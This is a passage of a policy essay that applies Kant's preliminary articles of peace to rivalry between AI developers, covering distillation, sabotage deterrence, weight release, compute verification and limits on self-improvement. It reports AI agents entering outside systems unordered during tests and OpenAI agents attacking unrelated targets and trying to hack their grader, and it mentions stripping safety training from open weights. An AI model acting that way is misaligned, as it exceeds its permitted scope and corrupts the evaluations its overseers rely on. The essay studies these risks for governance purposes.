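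The example supports accepted verification better than it supports spying. Satellite surveillance does not require a Soviet officer to betray his country, so Kant's objection to encouraging dishonesty does not apply. The two governments also wrote the arrangement into a treaty, so it easily passes the publicity test.

But satellite spying began before the treaty. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory. The American government claimed that the plane had been studying the weather, Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks after the plane came down. That August the Americans recovered their first film from a spy satellite. Satellites photographed Soviet missile sites without permission for the next twelve years, and without satellites neither side could have been confident that a limit on missiles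 was worth signing. So Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez are right that unauthorised observation can prepare the way for an agreement. It seems to do the least harm when it requires no traitor, no intrusion and no cover story.

Their other example does involve a traitor, George Blake, a British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union. He told the Soviets about a British plan to tap their telephone lines in Berlin. The Soviets knew about the taps, the British listened, and both sides could see that the other was not about to attack. This was a lucky side effect of Blake's treason, which also exposed many agents working for the West. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez quote Vladimir Putin's praise of Blake's contribution to peace, but Putin is a former KGB officer and not an impartial judge.

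Bitton also argues that states owe each other basic openness about their strategic intentions. Elections, parliaments and a free press provide much of this openness in a liberal democracy, and spying can provide it elsewhere. By this reasoning, rivals have less justification for spying on a developer in California than on one in a country without a free press.

### Checking a rival's safety and copying its technology

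A developer can learn a lot about a rival's safety without stealing anything. It can pay for the rival's model like any other customer, test it and publish the results. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the size of data centres. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models by agreement and published the results.

That August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies disagreed about which uses were acceptable, but both treated checking a rival's safety as legitimate.

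Anthropic made a much more serious accusation in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of nearly 700 per account. The developers used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures for each company:

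| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What they sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | working independently, using tools, programming |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | programming, coordinating several tools |

These figures come from one company and describe three of its competitors. MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent.

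Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, since developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. But it accuses the three companies of breaking its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. Fortune (2026) discussed where industry-standard practice begins. Anthropic is also not in a strong position to complain about training on other people's work, because it agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

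The comparison with espionage is weak here, because nobody inside Anthropic had to betray it. If the account is correct, the three companies got their answers from a product that Anthropic sells to the public. They resemble a restaurant owner who promises not to copy a rival's dishes, then books a table there every night under a false name to work out the recipes.

The false name is the more serious part. A customer who accepts terms while intending to break them has made the kind of secret reservation that Article 1 forbids, though accepting terms of service is not signing a peace treaty. If every developer did this, companies would restrict access to their models, and outside researchers who test them for safety would probably lose access too. Rivals also could not agree to keep a dangerous model from certain users if they were all using false identities to access each other's models.

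Copying under a true name does not threaten a later agreement in this way, so it is a matter for contracts and courts. It can still make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and copying is a cheap way to shrink it. Stealing a whole model would be worse, because the thief could remove its safeguards and could not claim even a doubtful right to it under a customer agreement.

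### Hiring staff and protecting whistleblowers

Article 6 forbids a state to incite treason among the enemy's subjects. An employee, unlike a subject, may leave to join a competitor. California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that would stop her, and offering a rival's engineer double her salary is ordinary competition. Paying her to bring the source code with her, or to stay in her job and pass on information about her employer, is the closest equivalent to inciting treason.

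In September 2025 Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, claiming that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to obtain source code and details of how xAI ran its data centres. OpenAI said it had no interest in another company's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the former employees had done but alleged too little misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to amend it.

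The judge was applying trade-secret law, but Kant's article requires something similar, because a company hasn't incited an act unless it encouraged someone to do it. A company can end up with a rival's files because a new employee kept them without being asked. If it wants rivals to believe it didn't ask for the files, it can require new staff to confirm that they have brought nothing with them, and keep them off closely related work for a few months.

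Courts can also repair some of the damage. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, accused Uber of using files about self-driving cars that an engineer had downloaded before leaving Waymo. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and the two companies became partners in 2023. Repairing the damage is much harder across borders. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets while he was involved with companies in China, but it had no power over those companies.

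Whistleblowers also reveal what their employers want to keep secret, so an embarrassed company can easily call them traitors. They differ from recruited insiders mostly in whom they tell. If an engineer tells a regulator that her company hid a failed safety test, her report gives competitors no design or training method, but it does give them a reason to believe company reports that no insider contradicts. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

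The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear disarmament. A treaty would require every state to pass a law making it the right and duty of its citizens to report violations. An act that Kant might have called treason would then be lawful, with the consent of the state whose secrets were at stake. Rival developers could adopt the same rule for their own employees, which is different from secretly paying each other's employees. They would also have to avoid planting false complaints, because a regulator who has received several will be slower to act on a true one.

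### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Article 5 forbids forcible interference. Between companies, the closest equivalent would be coercing a rival's directors, or breaking into its systems and changing how it runs. An open offer to buy control does not count. When Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI in February 2025, its board was free to reject the offer and did so.

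Kant's article against forcible interference in another state's constitution and government applies less clearly to sabotaging a rival's AI project, because a training run is not part of either. Kant also tells states to tolerate a neighbour's bad example, but a project that might escape control or give its owner power over everyone else does more than set a bad example, so sabotaging it is closer to a preventive attack than to overthrowing a government.

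Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, has since gone to Meta to lead its AI work. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. It concerns states, not companies, and runs roughly as follows:

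1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. The others could not rely on its promise not to do so, and would rather sabotage its project than take the risk.
3. They would be able to, because the project needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or defend.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for sole control.

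The available means escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to know this sequence in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also propose inspections.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that states will be tempted to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone adopts their scheme. They point out that Russia would not be much reassured if America promised to use superintelligence peacefully. They conclude that states can only choose whether the threat of sabotage is orderly or disorderly. The clearest line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They also think the threat would lead to cooperation, because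 states that can already disable each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections, and an agreement to halt development would need some way to stop cheating.

Part of this argument may pass Kant's publicity test, because a deterrent threat has to be public to work. Unlike Kant's state that plans to attack a neighbour for growing too strong, a state that says "we will disable any project that begins a recursion" lets its rival stay safe by not beginning one. Kant's permission in *The Metaphysics of Morals* to attack a menacing power also seems to support the scheme, though he calls such an attack legitimate only in a lawless condition, which states have a duty to leave.

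The lower steps of the escalation ladder are much harder to defend on Kant's terms. Hendrycks and colleagues count insiders, including coerced ones, among the means of covert sabotage. This is uncomfortably close to the case of Frederick's citizen, whose family was threatened, and Article 6 forbids a state to use the enemy's subjects in this way. A government also could hardly announce that it was blackmailing a rival's engineers, because the rival would immediately start looking for them. Even if a state could defend an announced threat to disable a data centre, the same argument would not justify every method of carrying it out.

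### Whether the threat would keep the peace

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI development lacks most of the clarity of nuclear deterrence, in which each side knows what it must not do, can see a launch and knows who launched it. A developer can approach a dangerous capability in many small steps, none of which looks like an attack. Outsiders may not be able to see the work, and a victim of sabotage may not be able to tell who was responsible. Sabotage could also fail or start a war. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer risking American dominance to attempting sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise objects that a state would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than proponents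 of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assume.

A hypothetical example shows why poor observation matters. A rival begins a forbidden project in one year out of ten. Intelligence agencies detect it 80 percent of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 20 percent of the other years. Over a hundred years, they would raise 8 true alarms and 18 false ones. If a state attacked at every alarm, more than two-thirds of its attacks would be against an innocent rival.

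Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme, and that inspections would improve visibility. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. Both replies have some merit, but the first assumes that states will begin inspections before one of them acts on a false alarm.

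They also argue that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because a state will hesitate to start a project that somebody is likely to wreck. Elsewhere in the essay, they say that a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This only works if the rival knows it was sabotaged and has some idea who did it. If a training run goes wrong for no apparent reason, its owner is likely to blame a software error and start again.

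Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat of sabotage deters at all, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. For example, if success is worth 100 and saboteurs stop four projects out of five, a state that tries gains 20 on average, before counting losses from failed attempts, while one that gives up gains nothing. The state will try unless it expects to lose more than 25 on each failure. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. They add that if the state also refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions.

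But protection could make the situation worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers became good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND considers deliberately leaving AI systems vulnerable to reassure a rival. He notes that this would be difficult in the United States, where private companies own most of the systems and many parts have backups.

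Rehman and colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the state trying to dominate everybody else. Each side has a point, but without a court, each state would decide for itself whether it was facing coercion or an attempt at domination.

Some proposals are less aggressive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI infrastructure able to withstand attacks and developing ways to counter new enemy capabilities, without trying to slow anyone down. A government could build resilience without secret agents or trust in a rival, and could announce it without provoking anyone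 very much. But resilience would not prevent a rival from losing control of its own system, which is the danger where the case for MAIM is strongest.

None of this gives a company permission to sabotage another. Mueller observes that much of his analysis of deterrence also applies to AI companies that attack their commercial rivals, but companies are subject to governments. A developer that believes a rival's project is dangerous can warn a regulator, publish its evidence or go to court. These remedies may be slow, and they may not work at all across a border, but in those cases governments should decide what to do.

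Secret sabotage between developers would also do harm beyond the project it hit, because it would make ordinary failures look suspicious. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. If developers were known to sabotage one another, Meta would have had to consider whether each interruption was an attack. A developer whose model misbehaved in a safety test might also wonder whether the model had learned to do so or somebody had tampered with it. Companies could then hardly agree on what the tests meant, which is why the ban on secret sabotage is strict.

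### Intrusions nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems during tests without being ordered to. Kant's sixth article covers acts of hostility that a state "permits" in one English translation, or "allows itself" in the one Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez quote. The German verb, *sich erlauben*, is closer to the second. Read literally, the article covers what a state chooses to do, so an accident would fall outside it.

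In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off the coast of Albania, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, even though Albania had failed to warn the ships and Britain was collecting evidence.

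A developer whose agents have already broken into an outside system is in a position somewhat like Albania's. It may not have intended the first intrusion, but it now knows that one can happen. If it runs the same test again with the same controls, it has chosen to take that risk with other people's computers, and it is fair to say that it "permits" any intrusion that follows.

Negligence and treachery damage different kinds of trust. A developer that breaks into a rival's systems on purpose gives its rivals little reason to believe its promises. One that loses control of an agent may be sincere, but its rivals learn that it can't always do what it promises. That also hurts the prospects for a later agreement, because a company can't usefully promise to keep its agents inside a test environment if it doesn't know how.

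Rivals may also be unable to tell whether an agent stole files on its own or on its developer's orders. A company that wanted a competitor's files could send an agent to take them and then blame the agent. Wildeford and Delaney worry that victims of autonomous systems may have nobody they can identify and punish. The more often developers offer this excuse, the less rivals will believe it, even when it is true. An honest developer therefore has a reason to go beyond an apology and let an outside investigator see the agent's instructions and the records of what it did.

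States have recovered from accidents much worse than these. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died, and the two countries came close to war. Russia agreed to an international inquiry, which found that there had been no torpedo boats, and paid £66,000 in compensation. Less than three years later, Britain and Russia settled their main disputes in Asia by treaty. They did so mainly because they were worried about Germany, but the accident had not made an agreement impossible.

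The Russians admitted the shooting, let outsiders examine it and paid for the damage. A developer can do the same. Prompt disclosure helps the victim, and an independent account of the agent's instructions can show that nobody ordered the intrusion. To show that later agents won't intrude, the developer also has to change its controls and let outsiders test them, and it may have to stop similar work in the meantime. OpenAI's pause in September delayed its own work, which makes it more convincing than a statement of regret.

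If an agent has brought back something valuable, such as a competitor's training code, the developer is responsible for what it does with the files. It can seal them without studying them, tell the owner, and have an outsider confirm that it has deleted them. If its engineers read the files first, the developer has committed theft, even if it acquired them by accident.

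## Acts that make a later agreement impossible

The shooting in the North Sea nearly started a war, but Britain and Russia could still make a treaty afterwards because they controlled their own fleets and could find out what had happened. Rivals can lose these abilities even if they bear each other no grudge. Suppose every leading developer agrees to withdraw a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. If one of them put that model on the internet a year earlier for anyone to copy, they can no longer withdraw it.

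A foreclosing act removes the trust, the means of verification or the control that a later agreement would need. The acts in this section, which a developer can commit without lying, mainly damage verification and control, whereas treachery mainly damages trust.

### Provisional right

Kant thinks people may own things before they share a common law, though their property isn't secure until they do. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he says that a person who takes control of a field before there are courts holds it provisionally, in anticipation of a law that could confirm or correct the boundary. He says the same of whatever states acquire by war (6:350).

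Elisabeth Ellis bases her reading of Kant in *Kant's Politics* (2005) on this provisional right. Most political life takes place between lawlessness and justice, and on her reading, Kant's rule for it is to always leave open the possibility of entering a lawful condition. This rule allows the farmer to fence off too much land, as long as someone can still correct it.

Kant used similar reasoning in his 1784 essay on enlightenment. He imagines clergymen who swear to keep a creed unchanged forever, and says their contract would be void even if parliaments and solemn peace treaties confirmed it. He argues that one generation may not prevent the next from correcting errors (8:38–39). By this reasoning, an act that makes a later agreement impossible wrongs people who come later, as well as undermining trust between enemies. The rivals cannot excuse each other on those people's behalf, and one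 rival's breach does not release the other from its duty to them.

The rule covers only acts that make a common law impossible. It would be absurd if it covered every irreversible act, because it would then forbid building a dam, which floods a valley more or less permanently.

### Harder or impossible

In the late 1960s the United States developed missiles that could each drop several warheads on separate targets. A ban on testing them would have been fairly easy to check, because the Soviet Union could watch test flights from a distance. But once the tests were complete, satellite images couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. In April 1970 the Senate urged both superpowers to suspend new strategic weapons, but the Air Force began deploying the missiles in June.

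Testing missiles with several warheads made a later agreement much harder to reach, but not impossible. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, negotiators counted every missile of a type tested with several warheads as carrying several. A treaty signed in 1991 let inspectors check how many warheads the missiles carried, but by then both sides had added thousands.

Whether an act rules out an agreement therefore depends on what the agreement would need to control and whether anyone could restore the missing means of control in time. The same act can rule out one agreement and leave another open. Timing matters because AI developers measure their leads in months, whereas the superpowers survived a delay of two decades. Most unfriendly acts, such as suing a competitor or insulting its chief executive, only make agreement harder, and a strict ban on them would be unreasonable.

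### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can switch the model off or block a customer. Once the developer has published the weights, it can only ask people to delete their copies.

It also loses control over the model's safeguards. Pranav Gade and colleagues, in *BadLlama* (2023), removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Developers may be able to do better by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with small models, which then resisted extensive retraining on texts about biological threats. But the models could still use such information if somebody supplied it in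 the prompt.

The case for open release is serious. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports independent auditors but wants both open and closed models to thrive so that a handful of companies does not control the technology. Open weights also let researchers study a model without its maker's permission. In Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, says "the genie's out of the bottle" because models with dangerous abilities are already public.

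Kurtz's point justifies releasing a model only if it is no more dangerous than those people can already download. Nadella's argument is stronger, since an agreement that left only three or four companies with powerful AI might be bad for everybody else. But he could get much of what he wants if developers gave outside researchers and smaller companies access under contract, which the developers could later withdraw.

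Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later agreement can restrict that model. An agreement on later, more capable models would still be possible, but inspectors would find it harder to enforce, because thousands of people could build on the published weights with much less computing than a new model needs. A strict ban on publishing weights is therefore justified only for models that rivals or governments would plausibly need to restrict. An outsider should test for that before release, and a developer that is unsure can wait, since it can still publish the weights later.

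### Making computing capacity untraceable

Inspectors can count advanced AI chips, but they cannot see an idea for a better training method. The chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the largest projects, and argued that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable.

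*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

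Hidden chips would weaken such a system. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six methods independently has an even chance of catching a cheat. Together they would miss one cheat in 64. But the first three work only on chips that inspectors know about. If a developer has hidden its chips, only the three methods that rely on people are left, and they would miss one cheat in eight.

A small number of hidden chips may be enough to break an agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and would require states to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In practice an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations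 a second. At that rate, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit, and a thousand about a month. The draft would also ban research that threatens the agreement's verifiability, which is in effect a ban on acts that make a later agreement impossible.

A developer has legitimate reasons to be discreet about its chips. Competitors could estimate its next model from how many it has, and a government that fears sabotage will not want to publish the address of a data centre. Surveillance is also a political worry. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" (Cuthbertson, 2023, *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop*). Baker and colleagues share some of this concern and call for guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power.

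None of these reasons requires a developer to make its chips impossible to trace. It can keep their location and number confidential and still hold accurate records of which chips it bought and how it used them. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors could later satisfy themselves that it had declared all its uranium, partly because the enrichment plant had kept its operating records. If a developer buys chips through shell companies and destroys the paperwork, inspectors have no records from which to reconstruct its holdings. A strict ban should cover this conduct but leave the developer latitude about what it tells competitors today.

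### Self-improvement that its developer cannot stop

A party to an agreement must be able to do what it promises. If a developer's AI systems were designing and training their successors and the developer could no longer stop them, it could not keep any agreement about those systems. Letting this happen would rule out more later agreements than any other act.

Amodei wrote in September that AI was already helping to build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluation group METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff, and METR's researchers think much of the increase comes from AI's help.

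People can still stop this process, since they decide whether to start each training run. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law to keep it that way. Developers would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. UA.News reports that he compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying out its own shorter wait, and will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training.

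In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by TechTrenches, adds that the rule exempts safety research and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

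Both objections are fair. But a fixed wait also lets staff regularly test whether they can hold the process back, which matters more here than the number of days. A developer could go further and rehearse a stop by shutting down all its automated research for a week to see whether people can still run the company's code, security and training. If they can't, the developer has already lost some of its ability to stop, even though no machine has resisted shutdown.

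The usual defence of starting such a process, that a careful developer should get there before somebody else does, works only if that developer's success would stop its rival from trying. Suppose the careful developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping control and its careless rival has 50 percent. It then seems better for the careful one to win, but if both go ahead, the chance that both keep control is 45 percent, lower than either figure alone. Each developer would also be judging its own carefulness, and few think they are careless.

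### Keeping every authority from regulating

A later agreement may have to take the form of a law, partly because competition law limits what American companies can agree to among themselves. So a developer could also make an agreement impossible by ensuring that no authority can regulate.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei attacked the moratorium in the *New York Times*. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes, he objects that it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal one. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to.

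Supporters of a moratorium reasonably complained that a developer that has to follow fifty different sets of rules may spend more on lawyers than on safety, and that small companies will suffer more from this than large ones. Anthropic has not been entirely consistent either. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that a draft bill the company had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's language on federal rules overriding state ones.

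Lobbying against a particular law is normal politics, even if the law is a good one, because the next legislature can still pass it. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have made regulation harder but not impossible, since Congress could in principle have repealed it after a year. But Congress might not have had the votes, and ten years is a long time in an industry where a model is old after six months. The ban would also have applied regardless of what the states wanted to regulate or how dangerous AI had become.

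The strict version of the norm should be narrow, since otherwise a company could accuse anyone who opposes a bill it supports of making a later agreement impossible. It would forbid a developer from trying to remove *every* authority's power to act, for instance by backing a ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them, or by threatening to move its models to whichever country promises never to inspect them. A developer could still argue that the federal government should regulate instead of California.

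### Standing armies and the pace of development

Racing itself is the hardest case. Even if a developer publishes no weights, hides no chips and lobbies against no one, its speed may leave no time for an agreement.

Kant's third article says that standing armies "shall in time" be abolished. Kant objects that such armies provoke an arms race, and that hiring men to kill or be killed uses them as machines in the hands of the state, which violates the rights of humanity in their persons (8:345). The second objection has no real counterpart at an AI developer, where an unhappy engineer can resign. The arms race does have one, because each developer's new model, whatever its purpose, gives the others a reason to hurry.

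Yet Kant puts this article among the prohibitions with latitude. He gives no specific reason, but a state that disbanded its whole army at once might tempt its neighbours to invade. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is similar. A developer therefore seems to have latitude over its pace, and may slow down gradually and take account of what its rivals do, provided it keeps working toward a common limit.

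The comparison is weaker in one respect, though. A king who keeps his army for another ten years can still disband it in the eleventh, and his latitude assumes that he will be able to comply later. A developer that races until it loses control of its systems can no longer slow down. Its delay amounts to a postponement to the Greek calends, a date that never comes, which Kant refused to accept. If there is a point of no return, the latitude stops serving its purpose before the developer reaches that point.

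### How much slowing the developers propose

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for going more slowly. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the other is the Hugging Face incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argues that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk.

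He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators employee-like access, somewhat as banking supervisors work inside banks. Then companies in democratic countries would set common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News reports that he suggested starting those agreements with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and considered a speed limit on self-improvement much harder to achieve. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison fits in a way he may not have intended, because the 1972 cap covered missiles but left both sides free to add warheads.

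Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turns the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend its delay of at least six weeks if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. The delay affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. But the company is continuing smaller-scale research, which Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) also mentions, and Amodei acknowledges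 that this research will recover part of the lost time.

TechTrenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened, since nobody outside saw the original schedule. The post also claims that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, describing it as a business risk. An evaluator inside the company could settle such doubts, and Anthropic has begun to let some evaluators in. However, thezvi thinks the developers are not granting the full access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

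OpenAI's proposal of the same day has a more ambitious goal but gives less detail on how to reach it. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because a system far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if its designers got its values right. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can reliably monitor what the model is doing.

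Altman called this "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full. In 2023, OpenAI had suggested a cap on how much AI could improve each year and an international body to enforce it, but the new post includes no enforcer or penalty. Still, staged limits suit Kant's distinction quite well. A developer would have latitude about its speed between thresholds but would have to stop at each one until it had met the condition.

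### Sacks and Huang

David Sacks replied "go ahead" to the first essay. According to the Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can slow down without a law if their unreleased models are dangerous. He says that making regulation a condition of their restraint would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". He also doubts their motives, because a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack could face enormous claims for damages, and customers prefer models that behave predictably. He thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

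A year earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture" based on fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed about the motive, and judged from long experience of corporate spin that the company's leaders were not faking their concern.

Sacks is right about acts that would make a later agreement impossible. A developer needs neither a law nor its rivals' consent to refrain from starting a process it could not stop. If it says the danger is real and goes ahead because Congress has not acted, it deserves his contempt. He is less convincing about the ordinary pace of development. A developer that slows down alone can lose customers and staff to a faster one without slowing the industry much, so it can reasonably slow somewhat and ask for a rule that covers the others. Anthropic's delay at least shows that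 not all of its restraint depended on a law.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects any slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*, quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can". When President Trump argued that a slowdown would help China, Huang promised him that it would not happen. Huang has an obvious interest in the race because Nvidia sells the chips developers use, but that does not make him wrong. If AI cures diseases, people will die because of delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, says much the same. But a slowdown would delay such cures without preventing them. Huang's advice makes sense only if running fast cannot lead to something irreversible, and the developers' own reports from this summer make that hard to take for granted.

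### When latitude over pace runs out

Suppose that, at the present speed, developers are 12 months away from systems that they could not control. Suppose also that rivals need 15 months from today to negotiate a limit and set up the means to verify it. The longer they continue at full speed, the more sharply they will have to slow down afterwards to gain the missing three months:

| Months at full speed before slowing | Speed needed afterwards, compared with today |
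|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 12 | none: they must stop |

If the companies start now, they need to give up only a fifth of their speed, but if they wait 11 months, they have to give up three-quarters of it, just when the models are most valuable and each company is most afraid of the others. Their latitude therefore shrinks well before the danger arrives. If help from AI doubles the speed, the 12 months become 6.

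These figures are invented, and the problem is worse in practice because nobody knows the real ones. A developer that thinks it has 12 months may have 9, and in that case, after six months at full speed, it would need to slow to a third of its speed instead of two-thirds. Uncertainty about where a danger begins is normally a reason to slow down earlier. Some people doubt that the danger exists at all. If they are right, developers that slow down will have lost some time and money, which is a real loss but one they can make up later.

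A single developer cannot gain the missing three months alone, so it may let its speed depend partly on what the others do. It has less latitude the closer it seems to be to the last step, which is starting a process it could not stop. That step is strictly prohibited whatever the others do, because it is a single act, like poisoning a general, and a developer needs no time to comply with a ban on it.

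A developer still has to recognise the step in time. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out, and a chief executive with shareholders and a rival a few weeks behind is badly placed to notice. A developer could list in advance the signs it would look for, such as a model that has disabled its monitoring or a research process that staff failed to halt in a rehearsal, and give an outside evaluator the right to publish when one appears.
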